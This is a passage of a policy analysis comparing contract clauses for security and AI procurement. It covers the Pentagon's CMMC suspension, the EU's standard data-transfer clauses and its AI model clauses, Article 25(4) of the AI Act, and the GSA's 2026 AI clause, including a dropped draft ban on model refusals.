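On 13 July 2026 the Department of War suspended the second and all later phases of CMMC. Its announcement, *Forging the Arsenal of Freedom* (2026), cited "prohibitive compliance costs" and argued that CMMC was driving innovative companies out of defence work. Small businesses make up about three-quarters of the industry, according to GAO.

CSIS reports a Pentagon estimate that a first outside assessment at Level 2 would cost a small company about $102,000, including about $31,000 for the assessment firm and the rest for preparation, paperwork and staff time. It also cites a Small Business Administration (SBA) estimate that total costs could reach about $594,000. The law firm Troutman Pepper Locke (2026) describes the SBA's figure as the cost of certification, but CSIS treats it as a total and warns that some critics confuse the price of an assessment with the larger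 cost of meeting the standard.

Contractors had already promised to meet the standard. The Pentagon left out the cost of new systems and security staff because it assumed firms handling this information had paid for them years ago. If CSIS is right about what the SBA counted, much of the $594,000 is the cost of complying with the 2016 clause, and complaints about that cost are partly evidence that firms hadn't complied.

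The figures also suggest that the incentive to comply may have been weak. If compliance costs a firm $594,000 and getting caught with a false score costs it $4.6 million, as it did MORSECORP, then a firm that cared only about money would do better to lie unless its chance of getting caught was above about 13%. Legal fees and lost contracts would lower that threshold, and a smaller settlement would raise it.

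Small firms have better grounds to complain about when and why they must pay than about the total cost. A company seeking its first defence contract may have to pay for security systems and an assessment before it earns anything, while established competitors already have both. A contractor on a fixed-price contract has to recover the cost through future bids. Prime contractors have also demanded Level 2 from suppliers whose work doesn't currently involve controlled information, in case it later does. The supplier then pays for what CSIS sees as a kind of insurance for the prime contractor.

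The government causes some of the confusion. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon pores over heaps of industry feedback on CMMC reform*, reports complaints that the department marks controlled information inconsistently, which leaves firms unsure what they have to protect.

Defenders of certification reply that stolen weapons data does the same damage whether it came from a small supplier or a large one. Katie Arrington, formerly the department's chief information officer, argued against loosening the standard in *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it* (Arrington, 2026). The Cyber AB, which accredits the assessment firms and so has an obvious interest in the programme's survival, calls its market-based approach the opposite of bureaucracy, though it supports cutting duplicate paperwork. CSIS suggests loans or grants for small firms, which would reduce the burden without dropping the assessment.

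### Where certification stands in late 2026

The suspension left the original clause in force. Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements, report incidents and assess themselves, and the government still does some assessments itself. CSIS notes that the department also ordered officials to remove requirements for outside assessments from current solicitations.

A task force had 60 days to review the programme. Harper reports that the department received more than 1,100 responses to its request for comments, and that its chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, said over half favoured the pause and some reform. The assessment firms asked how the department would now prove that contractors followed the rules, and Davies acknowledged that this was still unresolved. Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026) reports that the task force had outlined several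 short- and medium-term steps by 27 October.

Some contractors are still pursuing certification despite the pause. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* describes a Redspin survey in which most respondents already had Level 2 certification or were still working towards it, and security spending had barely changed. Redspin sells CMMC assessments, and firms that answer its survey are probably more committed to certification than most. If the result holds more widely, firms may expect the requirement to return, or their customers may still be asking for it.

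### What the clause missed, and what would recur for AI

The department required security for about four years before it required a score, and for about nine years before it added outside certification to its contracts. A buyer that takes an AI developer's word that it tested a model is in much the same position as the department before 2020. So is an insurer that requires security for cover but relies on the applicant's answers.

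Checking would be harder for AI because people agree less about the tests. An assessor can see whether a login requires a second factor, but two competent teams can test the same model for dangerous behaviour and reach different results because they used different prompts or gave the model different tools. MORSECORP's score of 104 was clearly wrong because the consultant got a different result on the same scale. There is no such scale for "appropriate testing", so a court could seldom find a promise of it false. A drafter could instead ask the developer for facts its own staff would know, such as whether it ran a named set of tests on the exact version it delivered and gave the buyer all the results. An insider could expose a lie about these facts, although the tests might still be poor.

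The False Claims Act would help only where government money is involved. If the integrator in the hospital example lied to a private hospital about its testing, the hospital could sue, but the Act would generally not entitle an employee who revealed the lie to a share of the damages.

A prime contractor also can't look up its suppliers' scores in the government database, so it has to ask them. AI buyers would have the same difficulty. Certifying individual firms could also miss AI failures that, as Reed and colleagues pointed out, arise only when several firms' components are combined. Every firm in the chain could pass its own assessment without anyone testing the combination. The shortage of assessors might be less severe at the top of the AI supply chain, since far fewer companies develop large models than supply the Pentagon, but it could recur among the many firms that adapt those models.

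Davies pointed to a different gap in CMMC, which concentrates on data and doesn't cover the resilience of the machines on a production line. An AI clause could likewise protect the data that goes into a model without covering what the model does.

The clause also relies on an old list of requirements. It originally required whichever version of NIST SP 800-171 was current when the department invited bids. The department later fixed it to Revision 2, according to ND-ISAC's *Class Deviation—Safeguarding Covered Defense Information and Cyber Incident Reporting*. Revision 2 dates from 2020 and was last updated in January 2021. NIST published Revision 3 in May 2024, but GAO found that the department had not yet adopted it for CMMC. A fixed list gives contractors a stable target and keeps their scores comparable, but a list of AI tests fixed in January 2021 would predate the release of ChatGPT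 by almost two years.

Certificates can go out of date even when the list doesn't. Davies criticised CMMC for checking security at a single point in time even though threats keep changing. A CMMC certificate lasts three years, and an AI developer may replace its model several times in that period. An AI clause would therefore need to tie each test result to a specific model version and require new tests when the model changes.

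## The EU's standard clauses for sending personal data abroad

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, has written clauses for contracts it doesn't sign, whereas the Pentagon is a party to the contracts that contain its cybersecurity clause. A firm that wants to send personal data from the EU to a country whose privacy protection the Commission hasn't approved can sign the Commission's *standard contractual clauses* with the recipient. Neither side may alter the text, so the wording is nearly the same in every contract that relies on it. Whether the clauses make the data any safer depends on what the firms do after signing and on the recipient country's law.

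### The law behind the text

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts transfers of personal data out of the European Economic Area, which is the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Transfers are simplest when the European Commission has adopted an *adequacy decision*. *Explaining data adequacy* (Rijo, 2026) defines this as a formal finding that a country protects personal data to a standard "essentially equivalent" to EU law. In May 2025 Ireland's privacy regulator, the Data Protection Commission (2025), listed 15 countries and territories with such a decision, including Japan, the UK and the US. The US decision covers only companies that join a particular scheme. China and India weren't on the list.

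For other destinations, a firm needs a different safeguard. The law firm Simmons & Simmons says in *Irish Data Protection Commission fines TikTok €530 million* that the standard clauses are the most commonly used one, but it gives no figure. A corporate group can instead write its own binding rules for transfers between its companies, but a regulator must approve them first.

### What the 2021 version requires

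The current text, in the European Commission's *Implementing Decision (EU) 2021/914*, has four modules. They distinguish a *controller*, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a *processor*, which handles the data on a controller's behalf.

| Module | Sender | Recipient | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Controller | Controller | A European travel agency sends bookings to a hotel abroad |
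| 2 | Controller | Processor | A European hospital stores records with a foreign cloud company |
| 3 | Processor | Processor | A European payroll company hires a foreign subcontractor |
| 4 | Processor | Controller | A European data centre returns data to its foreign customer |

The parties choose the module that fits. They may put the clauses into a wider contract and add their own terms, as long as these don't contradict the clauses or harm the rights of the people the data is about. If the wider contract conflicts with the clauses, the clauses take priority. Parties that edit the clauses lose the legal protection that came with them.

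The parties write the appendix, which describes the data, the purpose of the transfer and the recipient's security measures. The clauses require the parties to provide "appropriate" security and consider encryption, but they contain no equivalent of the Pentagon's list of 110 requirements. Different firms can therefore sign the same clauses but promise very different levels of security.

Under Module 1, the recipient can't pass the data to another firm outside the EU unless that firm also accepts the clauses or an exception applies, such as an adequacy decision for that firm's country. A processor that hires a subcontractor must put "in substance, the same data protection obligations" into their contract, and it stays responsible for what the subcontractor does. This flow-down rule is more flexible than the Pentagon's, which requires identical wording. The Commission now also accepts, under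 certain conditions, two other sets of model clauses for passing data on, one from the Council of Europe and one from a network of Ibero-American regulators. The European Data Protection Board welcomed this change in November 2026 in *EDPB supports use of other models of contractual clauses for onward transfers*.

An optional *docking clause* lets a new firm join an existing contract. If the current parties agree, the newcomer fills in the appendix, signs it and takes on the rights and duties of a sender or recipient from that date. In the AI supply chain described earlier, a similar clause would let the developer join the hospital's contract if it were willing to sign. The developer would then owe the hospital the 72-hour notice directly.

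The people whose data the firms transfer, called *data subjects*, don't sign the contract, but the clauses make them third-party beneficiaries who can enforce most of the provisions against either firm. The law governing the contract must allow this. Data subjects can also ask for a free copy of the clauses, though the firms may remove trade secrets from it. In the first three modules, the recipient agrees to answer to an EU privacy regulator and submit to its audits.

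Data subjects are also better placed to recover their losses than the hospital was in the chain of capped contracts. If a foreign processor or its subcontractor breaks the clauses and harms a patient, she can claim full compensation from the European sender, which can then try to recover the money from the firm at fault. A liability cap elsewhere in the contract can't reduce her claim, because the clauses take priority. But she first has to discover that her data went abroad and was misused there, and the likely compensation may be too small to justify a lawsuit.

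### Why firms adopted it

A transfer without an approved safeguard is illegal, so the two firms need one, and the European Commission's *Standard Contractual Clauses* (2021) are free to use. The firms don't need a regulator's approval to use them, and they have little to negotiate because neither can change the wording. The Indian technology company HCLTech, for example, posts a copy of Module 2 under the Commission's heading.

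The Commission can also replace the text across the whole market. It published earlier versions in 2001 and 2010 and adopted a new one in June 2021. Firms then had until 27 September 2021 to stop using the old versions in new contracts, and until 27 December 2022, about 18 months after adoption, to replace them in existing ones. Unlike the bond issuers, these firms had no reason to wait for others to go first, because the old text would lose its legal effect on a known date. These deadlines don't show how many firms switched in time.

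### Schrems II and the limits of a contract

Even if both firms intend to keep their promises, the recipient's government may order it to hand over the data. The EU's highest court considered this problem in 2020 in Schrems II, a case named after Max Schrems, an Austrian privacy campaigner who had complained about Facebook's transfers to the US. US law let intelligence agencies collect foreigners' data from companies such as Facebook, and Europeans had little chance of challenging this in court.

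The Court of Justice of the European Union struck down the adequacy decision then in force for the US but upheld the standard clauses (*The Court of Justice invalidates Decision 2016/1250*, 2020). EUbusiness reports that the court accepted that the clauses can't bind foreign authorities because they are only a contract, but didn't think this alone made them invalid.

In *Schrems II*, the EU's Court of Justice made firms more responsible for checking that data sent under the clauses is protected. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Schrems II and Surveillance* (2020) explains that a transfer under the clauses needs the same "essentially equivalent" protection as one under an adequacy decision. The sender therefore has to consider the destination's law, including its national security law. If that law prevents equivalent protection, the sender must add protection or suspend the transfer, according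 to Thomas Helbing's *CJEU, judgment of 16 July 2020, C-311/18, Schrems II*. Encryption can help if only the sender holds the key, but not if the recipient has to read the data.

Under the 2021 clauses, both firms warrant that they have "no reason to believe" that the destination's laws or practices will prevent the recipient from keeping its promises. Before giving that warranty, they must consider such things as the type of data, the length of the processing chain and the authorities' powers. The recipient must try to tell the sender about government demands for data, and must challenge any demand it has reasonable grounds to think unlawful.

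A warranty about what a firm has reason to believe could reward firms for not investigating, as could the reporting duty in the HHS sample. The required assessment should prevent this, but it is hard to do well. The Commission's own judgment that US protection was adequate failed in court twice, in 2015 and 2020. A small software company, with far fewer staff than the Commission, now has to make a similar judgment about a foreign state.

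Outsiders cannot easily tell how well firms do these assessments. The clauses entitle a data subject to a copy of the contract but not of the assessment, which firms keep on file in case a regulator asks for it.

### Enforcement against Uber, Meta and TikTok

In August 2024 the Dutch privacy regulator fined Uber €290 million for sending European drivers' data to its US headquarters for more than two years without an approved safeguard. Uber had removed the standard clauses from its internal contract in 2021. It had some reason to, because the Commission offers the 2021 version of the clauses only for recipients whose handling of the data isn't already subject to the GDPR. Uber argued that its US company was subject to the law and so needed no separate safeguard. The regulator disagreed, and Uber said it would contest the fine.

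In May 2023 the Irish regulator fined Meta, Facebook's owner, €1.2 billion for continuing Facebook's transfers to the US after Schrems II, even though Meta had signed the clauses. The regulator found that the clauses and Meta's extra measures didn't make up for the weaknesses in US law, and ordered Meta to suspend the transfers. Meta appealed. In July, before the suspension took effect, the Commission adopted a new adequacy decision for the US, which had by then changed its surveillance rules. This arrangement between the EU and the US let Meta keep sending data, which redrafting its contract could not have done.

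TikTok stored European users' data in Singapore and the US, but staff in China could open it remotely, which counts as a transfer. For these transfers, TikTok relied on the standard clauses and some measures of its own. Its assessment of Chinese law found that laws on counter-espionage, national intelligence and other matters fell short of EU standards, but TikTok maintained that these laws didn't apply to remote access. In May 2025 the Data Protection Commission decided that TikTok had failed to "verify, guarantee and demonstrate" equivalent protection. It fined the company €485 million for the transfers and €45 million for a privacy policy that hadn't named China, and gave it six months to comply or suspend the transfers.

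Throughout the inquiry, TikTok told the regulator that it didn't store European users' data in China. A few weeks before the decision, it admitted that some had been on servers there, a problem it had discovered that February. TikTok had been wrong about where its own data was, despite its resources and the ongoing investigation. One case that a regulator chose to investigate isn't enough to judge the typical assessment, but most firms that sign the clauses have fewer resources and face much less scrutiny.

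TikTok appealed, arguing that it only had to satisfy itself that the data had adequate protection. In June 2026 the Irish High Court rejected this argument and upheld the finding that TikTok had broken the law. Arthur Cox's *The TikTok decision* (2026) explains that a firm's assessment must be adequate, and that a regulator can find a breach by identifying a gap in it, without studying the foreign law itself. This makes a poor assessment easier to punish, and the regulator does not have to show that a foreign authority ever looked at anyone's data.

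The regulator has had less success in stopping the transfers. The High Court put the suspension order on hold in November 2025. RTÉ reported that the court considered the risk to users limited and temporary, while the damage to TikTok would be nearly impossible to quantify. The Supreme Court agreed in April 2026. According to Arthur Cox, the High Court then set the order aside in June because the regulator had refused to consider a third expert opinion on Chinese law and hadn't explained why TikTok's newer privacy measures didn't justify a different order.

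The regulator must now reconsider its ban on TikTok's data transfers to China. The News International's *TikTok liability upheld while data transfer ban faces regulatory review* (2026) reports that the regulator will decide "in the coming period" whether to pursue fresh sanctions. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Irish court tells regulator to reconsider TikTok's China data-transfer ban* that TikTok can keep sending the data in the meantime. Stanciuc also describes the €530 million fine as upheld, although the court issued a separate judgment on the fines on 30 June, the day the article appeared.

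Large fines may have a weak effect if companies can put off paying them for years. The Irish regulator has fined companies a total of about €4.5 billion, but they had paid barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, by September 2026, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). A court must confirm each fine before the company has to pay.

### Uniform wording and uneven conduct

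A legal duty combined with a fixed text can put the same words into contracts across a market by a set date, including contracts between firms that could never have negotiated such terms. The EU's model clauses for buying AI lack this advantage because they are voluntary.

When every firm has to sign the same words, however, a signature doesn't show whether a firm is careful. Meta and TikTok, for example, both signed. The useful differences are in the appendix, where firms describe their security, and in the assessment, which outsiders rarely see. A compulsory AI clause would probably have the same weakness if it required "appropriate testing" and left the developer to fill in an annex. A hospital choosing between two suppliers would learn far more from the completed annex and the test results than from the clause.

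The drafter could avoid the blank annex by naming the tests in the fixed text, but the tests could then go out of date, as the Pentagon's list did, and the parties couldn't update them. The Commission took more than ten years to replace its 2010 clauses, and for the last three of those years firms used a text written for the law the GDPR had replaced.

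## The EU's model clauses for buying AI

Public bodies in the EU that buy AI can add model clauses to the contract. Unlike the data-transfer clauses, these are optional, and buyers can edit them. The European Commission's *Model contractual clauses for the public procurement of High-Risk AI* (2025) take most of their duties from the AI Act's rules for *high-risk* systems, which could seriously affect people's health, safety or fundamental rights. The first version came out in September 2023, while the Act was still under negotiation, and the current one on 5 March 2025.

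The Commission wrote the text for a group of public buyers that it supports, but according to the disclaimer, it is a working document that "does not reflect an official position of the European Commission". Buyers who use the text are fully responsible for doing so.

### What the supplier promises

Before delivery, the supplier must identify and reduce known and foreseeable risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, including those from foreseeable misuse. It must test the system against metrics and thresholds set in advance, in the buyer's environment if the buyer asks, and hand over the records. Risk management continues throughout the contract. But the supplier decides whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and the duty covers only risks that better design or technical information could reasonably reduce.

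The data used to develop the system must be relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible, and the supplier must check it for bias. A drafting note warns that this article assumes the supplier or its subcontractors have full access to the data. A firm that builds its product on another company's language model may never see the training data, so it could have trouble meeting these requirements.

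The technical documentation must let the buyer or an outsider judge whether the system complies. It includes signed and dated test reports and describes any pre-trained models from other firms. The system must also log events automatically. The supplier keeps the logs until the contract ends and then gives them to the buyer, but the buyer can opt for live access.

To allow human oversight, the supplier must design the system so that staff can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. The design must also help staff stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too heavily on a machine's answer. Accuracy and security must reach an "appropriate level", and annexes are supposed to give the details.

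An optional article requires the supplier to help the buyer explain a decision to the person it affects. The duty can extend to the source code and the data sets.

The audit right is probably the strongest protection. The buyer can audit the supplier once a year and after any substantial modification, interview its staff, visit its premises and publish the conclusions. A supplier that doesn't fix the defects by the buyer's deadline is in default. The buyer pays for the auditor and reimburses the supplier's reasonable costs, but it owes the supplier nothing if the audit finds a breach. The supplier also has to assess its own compliance before delivery, but an outside check happens only if the buyer orders one.

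A supplier that has reason to think its system breaks the clauses must correct the system immediately and tell the buyer. The clauses set no deadline in hours for reporting an incident, and they do not require the supplier to copy these duties into contracts with its own suppliers.

The clauses leave most financial terms to the main contract. In its notes on the 2023 version, the European Commission listed payment, acceptance, applicable law and liability among the matters left out. The 2025 text includes an indemnity, but only for claims about intellectual property, data protection or "equivalent rights". It might not cover a claim from someone who wrongly lost a benefit because of the system. A low liability cap in the main contract could also mean that the supplier pays little for breaching its safety duties. By default the supplier gets no extra fee for meeting the clauses, so it has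 to include the cost in its bid.

### What the light version drops

A second version covers systems that aren't high-risk under the Act but could still do harm. The table draws on a comparison in the Oregon State Bar's *A resource map EU model clauses for AI procurement*.

| Duty | High-risk version | Light version |
|---|---|---|
| Risk management, data, documentation, logs, oversight, accuracy | Included | Included, with small differences |
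| Quality management system | Included | Dropped |
| Compliance assessment before delivery | Included | Dropped |
| Audit | Included | Dropped |
| Help with a public AI register | Optional | Dropped |
| Help with a fundamental rights assessment | Optional | Included |
| Explanation of individual decisions | Optional | Included |

The light version is therefore stricter than the high-risk version on explanations, but it lacks the audit right. A buyer who starts from the light version would not notice the omission without knowing the high-risk version.

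### Filling in the accuracy annex

The annex on accuracy consists of one instruction: "Describe here the required levels of accuracy." Suppose a city wants a system that flags suspicious benefit claims for investigation. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists some systems that control access to essential public services as high-risk, so the city chooses the high-risk version of the clauses. The numbers below are invented.

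The city receives 100,000 claims a year, of which 2,000 are ineligible. Its lawyer writes "95% accuracy" in the annex. A system that flags 95% of the ineligible claims and wrongly flags 5% of the eligible ones meets that requirement exactly. It catches 1,900 ineligible claims but also flags 4,900 eligible ones, so 72% of its flags are mistakes. A system that never flags any claim would score higher, with 98% accuracy.

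A better entry would set separate limits for the two kinds of error. The city could require the system to flag at least 90% of ineligible claims and no more than 1% of eligible ones. That would reduce the number of people wrongly flagged to at most 980. But the system could wrongly flag 1% of eligible claimants overall and 5% of a minority that makes up a tenth of them, and that minority would then receive half of the wrong flags. So the annex also needs a limit for each group.

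It also has to describe the test. If the city checks only 300 eligible claims and allows up to three wrong flags, a system with a true error rate of 2%, twice the limit, would pass about 15% of the time. A system exactly at the 1% limit would fail about 35% of the time. The city needs thousands of past claims that caseworkers have carefully checked and the supplier has never seen. It should repeat the test for each new version.

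Someone also has to decide how many wrongly flagged families are acceptable for each ineligible claim caught. That is a political decision, and a supplier shouldn't make it by proposing a convenient number.

The annexes on transparency and human oversight are blank too. The security annex lists several kinds of attack the system should withstand, such as tampering with its training data, but sets no test for any of them.

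### Whether buyers can use the clauses, and whether they do

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a procurement law scholar, argues in *No meaningful progress on EU model clauses for AI procurement* that the 2025 update mostly tidied up references to the AI Act. He calls the accuracy article "an empty shell" and finds the accompanying commentary little help in filling in the annexes or fitting the clauses into a full contract. He thinks buyers need a library of worked-out options for each annex, which would take significant investment.

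Sanchez-Graells had argued more broadly about the 2023 version that few public buyers have the skill to write demanding annexes, and that those that do could probably have drafted similar clauses themselves. The rest will point to technical standards, negotiate with the supplier or ask bidders to propose their own terms. In each case somebody else sets the requirement, while the buyer may believe the clauses have dealt with the problem. He would prefer an independent authority that approves public purchases of AI and certifies the standards behind them.

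The benefits example supports much of this criticism. Still, an inexperienced buyer who sees a blank annex at least learns to ask about accuracy, and buyers can use the audit and documentation duties as written.

Others see the clauses as a reference for private contracts too. In *Model contractual clauses for AI procurement in the EU*, the law firm Cooley calls them a practical tool for any private organisation. Wall goes further in *EU model contractual clauses for AI procurement*, describing them as "rapidly becoming" a source of best practice for private buyers. The Oregon State Bar's resource map makes the same claim, but Wall also wrote the map. The law firms it quotes say only that private companies could use the clauses, which doesn't show that any have.

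None of these accounts cites a tender, a pilot result or a survey as evidence that the clauses are used. The buyers' group asks public authorities to report their use of the clauses to Public Sector Tech Watch, an online collection of cases. Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, notes that the collection has over 900 examples, but these are uses of AI, not of the clauses. Some buyers may be using the text without reporting it. Because EU public bodies have to advertise large contracts, a researcher could search the tender documents for the clauses' wording, which would be much harder for private contracts.

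### Article 25(4) and the supplier's own suppliers

If the city's supplier builds its system on another firm's language model, it will need information from that firm to keep its promises. Article 25(4) of the AI Act requires the *provider* of a high-risk system, usually the firm that develops it and puts it on the market, to have a written agreement with any third party whose AI system, tools, services, components or processes it uses in the system. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model.

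The law requires a contract but doesn't supply the wording. The AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, may recommend voluntary model terms for these agreements. Schnurr's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (June 2026) still discussed such terms as something the AI Office could develop. The public procurement clauses don't fill this gap because they cover the sale to the public buyer, one step further down the chain.

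Punzi, Tramacere and colleagues worked with developers and compliance staff at a bank to turn the Act's high-risk requirements into a checklist for recruitment software (*On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, 2026). A firm that uses another company's model is still legally responsible for the finished system, but they found that it may be unable to get the technical information it needs to show that it complies.

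It isn't clear who has to sign these agreements. Schnurr points out that the article seems to call for a direct agreement between the provider and each supplier. But a provider that gets a model through a cloud company may have no contract with the model's developer, or may not know who all the upstream firms are. And if an AI agent picks a web service while it is running, the provider can't sign an agreement with that service's supplier beforehand.

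Schnurr recommends passing information along the existing chain of contracts. The provider would have an agreement with the cloud company, which would get the information it needed from the developer. This would work like a flow-down, except that the Act specifies little about what the cloud company can demand from the developer. The cloud company could therefore be caught between two mismatched contracts, like the reseller in the hospital example.

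Schnurr also proposes limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system. Suppliers could rule out high-risk uses in their terms, but they couldn't rely on such a term if they had known about the use and accepted it. They could also refuse requests for information that the provider doesn't need for a specific legal duty. Schnurr worries that broad or uncertain duties could lead suppliers to withhold their products from useful fields such as medicine. The limits would also suit large technology companies that sell models and cloud services to many customers, such as Microsoft. Microsoft was among the companies that supported or contributed to the series in which the paper appeared, though the paper presents its views as the author's own.

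A public body can also become the provider. If the city used a general-purpose chatbot to screen benefit claims, it would probably take on the provider's duties under the Act. The chatbot's original provider would then have to cooperate with the city, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the product into a high-risk system. A sentence in the usage policy could leave the city with the provider's duties but no right to the information it needs to meet them.

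### Australian and English alternatives

Australia's government published its own AI model clauses on 17 March 2025. They are optional, like the EU's. *Legal update no327*, from the government's legal service, AGS, says they are mainly for sellers that use AI while providing a service and for custom-built AI systems. One clause on banned AI systems requires sellers to monitor their supply chains. *The DTA's model AI clauses*, from the law firm Mallesons, warns that sellers may not yet do this in a way that anyone could audit. The Society for Computers and Law's *EU AI Act Contractual Clauses* (2024) are only illustrative, and are written for two commercial parties under English law. They are more specific than the EU text about what happens after a breach. The other party can suspend its performance immediately for a listed material breach, and end the contract if the problem isn't fixed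 within 30 days. The clauses also turn Article 25(4) into a warranty by both parties that their suppliers have agreed in writing to help. But the drafters expect that a firm integrating someone else's AI won't want to promise more than the AI's provider has promised it.

### What the delay changes

The high-risk rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus on AI, a 2026 law amending the Act, postponed them. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025) timeline, updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for uses the Act lists as high-risk, such as recruitment, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

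Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. A system that meets the official standards is presumed to comply with the matching parts of the Act. The European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 only one standard, on quality management, had appeared, so buyers who hoped to fill in the annexes by citing a standard mostly can't do so yet. Raposo (2026) argues in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the amendments were largely cosmetic and only gave Brussels more time.

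According to the commentary on the clauses, they are meant to apply until the Act is fully in force, so the delay means they will be of use for longer. A city that buys a benefits system in 2026 can't yet rely on the Act's high-risk rules and has to get equivalent protection through its contract. If the contract runs past December 2027, agreeing the duties now also saves the city from renegotiating later.

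But suppliers now have less reason to accept the clauses, because the law doesn't yet require most of what they would be promising. Buyers may also push less hard. Reed and colleagues observe that buyers commonly negotiate protective terms when they could be liable to a regulator, and much of that liability for high-risk AI now starts later. Still, Schnurr reports that some companies building high-risk systems are already asking their suppliers for clarity about the coming duties.

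The Act also requires an "appropriate" level of accuracy, so the city would still have to decide how many wrong flags to allow once the rules applied.

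## The US civilian government's AI clause

The General Services Administration (GSA), the US government's main civilian purchasing agency, issued an AI clause, GSAR 552.239-7001, in September 2026 and made it mandatory for new contracts from 19 October. The GSA can put such a clause into contracts that buyers across the civilian government use, whereas the EU's model clauses for buying AI apply only if a public body chooses to use them. Most of the GSA clause restricts what vendors may do with government data, but it also requires them to report changes that weaken a model's safety guardrails, and it lets the government test the model and stop using it.

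### How GSA's terms reach other agencies

Civilian agencies often buy commercial AI through contracts that GSA has already set up. The best-known of these channels is the Multiple Award Schedule, which Jessica Tillipman, a procurement law scholar at George Washington University, describes in *The GSA's Draft AI Clause Is Governance by Sledgehammer* (Tillipman, 2026). An agency that places an order under a vendor's schedule contract gets the clauses in that contract. Parker Poe's *General Services Administration Proposes New AI Data Safeguarding* (2026) lists other government-wide contracts that could include the AI clause. Agencies spend tens of billions of dollars a year through GSA's contracts.

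GSA can also change contracts it has already signed. From time to time it revises the schedule's standard terms, in what it calls a "refresh", and sends existing contractors a "mass modification" to accept. According to Nextgov's *GSA proposes sweeping changes to Multiple Award Schedule program* (2026), contractors would have had 60 days to accept most of the changes GSA proposed that March. GSA can therefore update a whole market's contracts by a set date, as the European Commission did when it replaced its data-transfer clauses.

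Vendors object that the clause departs from how the government normally buys commercial products. Under the Federal Acquisition Regulation, agencies are generally supposed to accept customary market terms, though they can add others with a legal basis or a waiver.

Several of the clause's requirements come from White House policy. Two memoranda from the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB), M-25-21 on how agencies use AI and M-25-22 on how they buy it, favour American AI. In July 2025 the president signed Executive Order 14319, "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", which requires agencies to buy only models that follow "unbiased AI principles". In December OMB issued M-26-04, which directed agencies to revise their procurement policies to match.

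### Three texts in seven months

GSA released the first draft on 6 March 2026, and Jenner & Block's *AI for GSA Contractors* (2026) warned that firms had only two weeks to comment. GSA later extended the deadline to 3 April. After strong objections, it published a rewritten draft on 17 June. It held a listening session in July and had received more than 75 comments by early August.

In late September, GSA issued the final text of the clause as a *class deviation*, which lets an agency depart from its own regulations before formal rulemaking. The deviation lasts until GSA withdraws it or makes it a regulation.

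The table compares the three texts. Its sources for the two drafts are the March draft itself (GSA's *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, 2026) and Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback* (2026), which compares them. Its sources for the final text are the law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* and K. Sophie Will's FedScoop article *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (2026).

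| | March draft | June draft | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | All contracts for "AI capabilities" | Language models that process government data, unless incidental or built into common products | Purchases where a language model is a material feature and handles government data |
| Foreign AI | Banned, including components | Contractors must "maximize" use of US-controlled models | Foreign-control rules remain, but contractors needn't pass them down for some open AI |
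| Political bias | Model must be neutral and avoid "ideological dogmas" such as DEI | Same principles, without the mention of DEI | "Reasonable efforts" at accuracy and objectivity |
| Flow-down | Contractor answers for every firm behind the AI | Separate clauses for four roles in the supply chain | AI subcontractors that handle government data |
| 72-hour notice | Security incidents | Security incidents | Material violations of the clause |
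| Government tests | Allowed, with no duty to disclose methods | Allowed, but government must explain a finding of bias | Allowed |
| Suspension | Until the vendor fixes the problem | Until the vendor fixes the problem | At any time |
| Cost of removing the system after termination | Contractor pays, with no cap | Capped, after notice and a chance to fix the problem | Capped at 25% of the affected order |

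The March draft was broad enough that it could have covered image recognition as well as chatbots, and AI that a contractor used only in its own work. The final text excludes a contractor's internal tools unless the contracting officer decides otherwise. It expressly includes document and productivity software with AI features. The June draft might have excluded some of that software because it exempted products such as word processors.

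The ban on foreign AI would have been hard to apply. The March draft defined American AI as systems "developed and produced in the United States". Tillipman asked whether this definition included a model from a US company whose training data had been processed overseas. The ban also went further than OMB's memoranda, in which OMB told agencies only to favour American products.

### The refusal ban that GSA dropped

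The March draft would have added some safety limits and loosened others. It gave the government a licence to use the AI "for any lawful Government purpose", which the Pentagon had already demanded. It also barred the system from refusing to produce outputs because of the vendor's "discretionary policies", though vendors wouldn't have had to retrain the model. The clause overrode any conflicting terms from the contractor or the model's developer, so a usage policy couldn't have restored the limits.

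Tillipman's objection was partly technical. Refusals that developers train into a model are hard to separate from those produced by the instructions and filters around it. She recalled asking ChatGPT whether a needle or a device was better for piercing a child's ears. It refused, probably because a filter had flagged a question about using needles on a child.

A vendor may use such a filter to block medical questions because it knows that the model's answers can be confidently wrong. Removing the block to comply with the refusal ban might break the draft's separate requirement that answers be truthful. The draft didn't settle who would bear the loss if an agency then relied on a wrong answer. Tillipman accepted that some refusals only protect a vendor's reputation and that removing them wouldn't give an agency worse answers, but GSA's wording treated them the same as refusals that guard against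 wrong answers.

Paragraph (j) let an agency and a contractor agree to revise some of the draft's terms for a particular order. These included the ban on refusals and the duty to report weaker guardrails, which was the main safety notice, but not the rule against political bias. Tillipman expected most agencies to accept the standard terms instead of negotiating.

In June, GSA removed the refusal ban and replaced the original licence with a narrower one. Jenner & Block's *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data Safeguarding Requirements* explains that the new licence covered only the purposes set out in the contract or order. FedScoop's account of the final text does not report that either of the original terms returned. The final clause still overrides conflicting vendor terms, including those a user accepts by clicking a button, but it now contains much less that a vendor's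 usage policy could conflict with.

### What remains of the rule against bias

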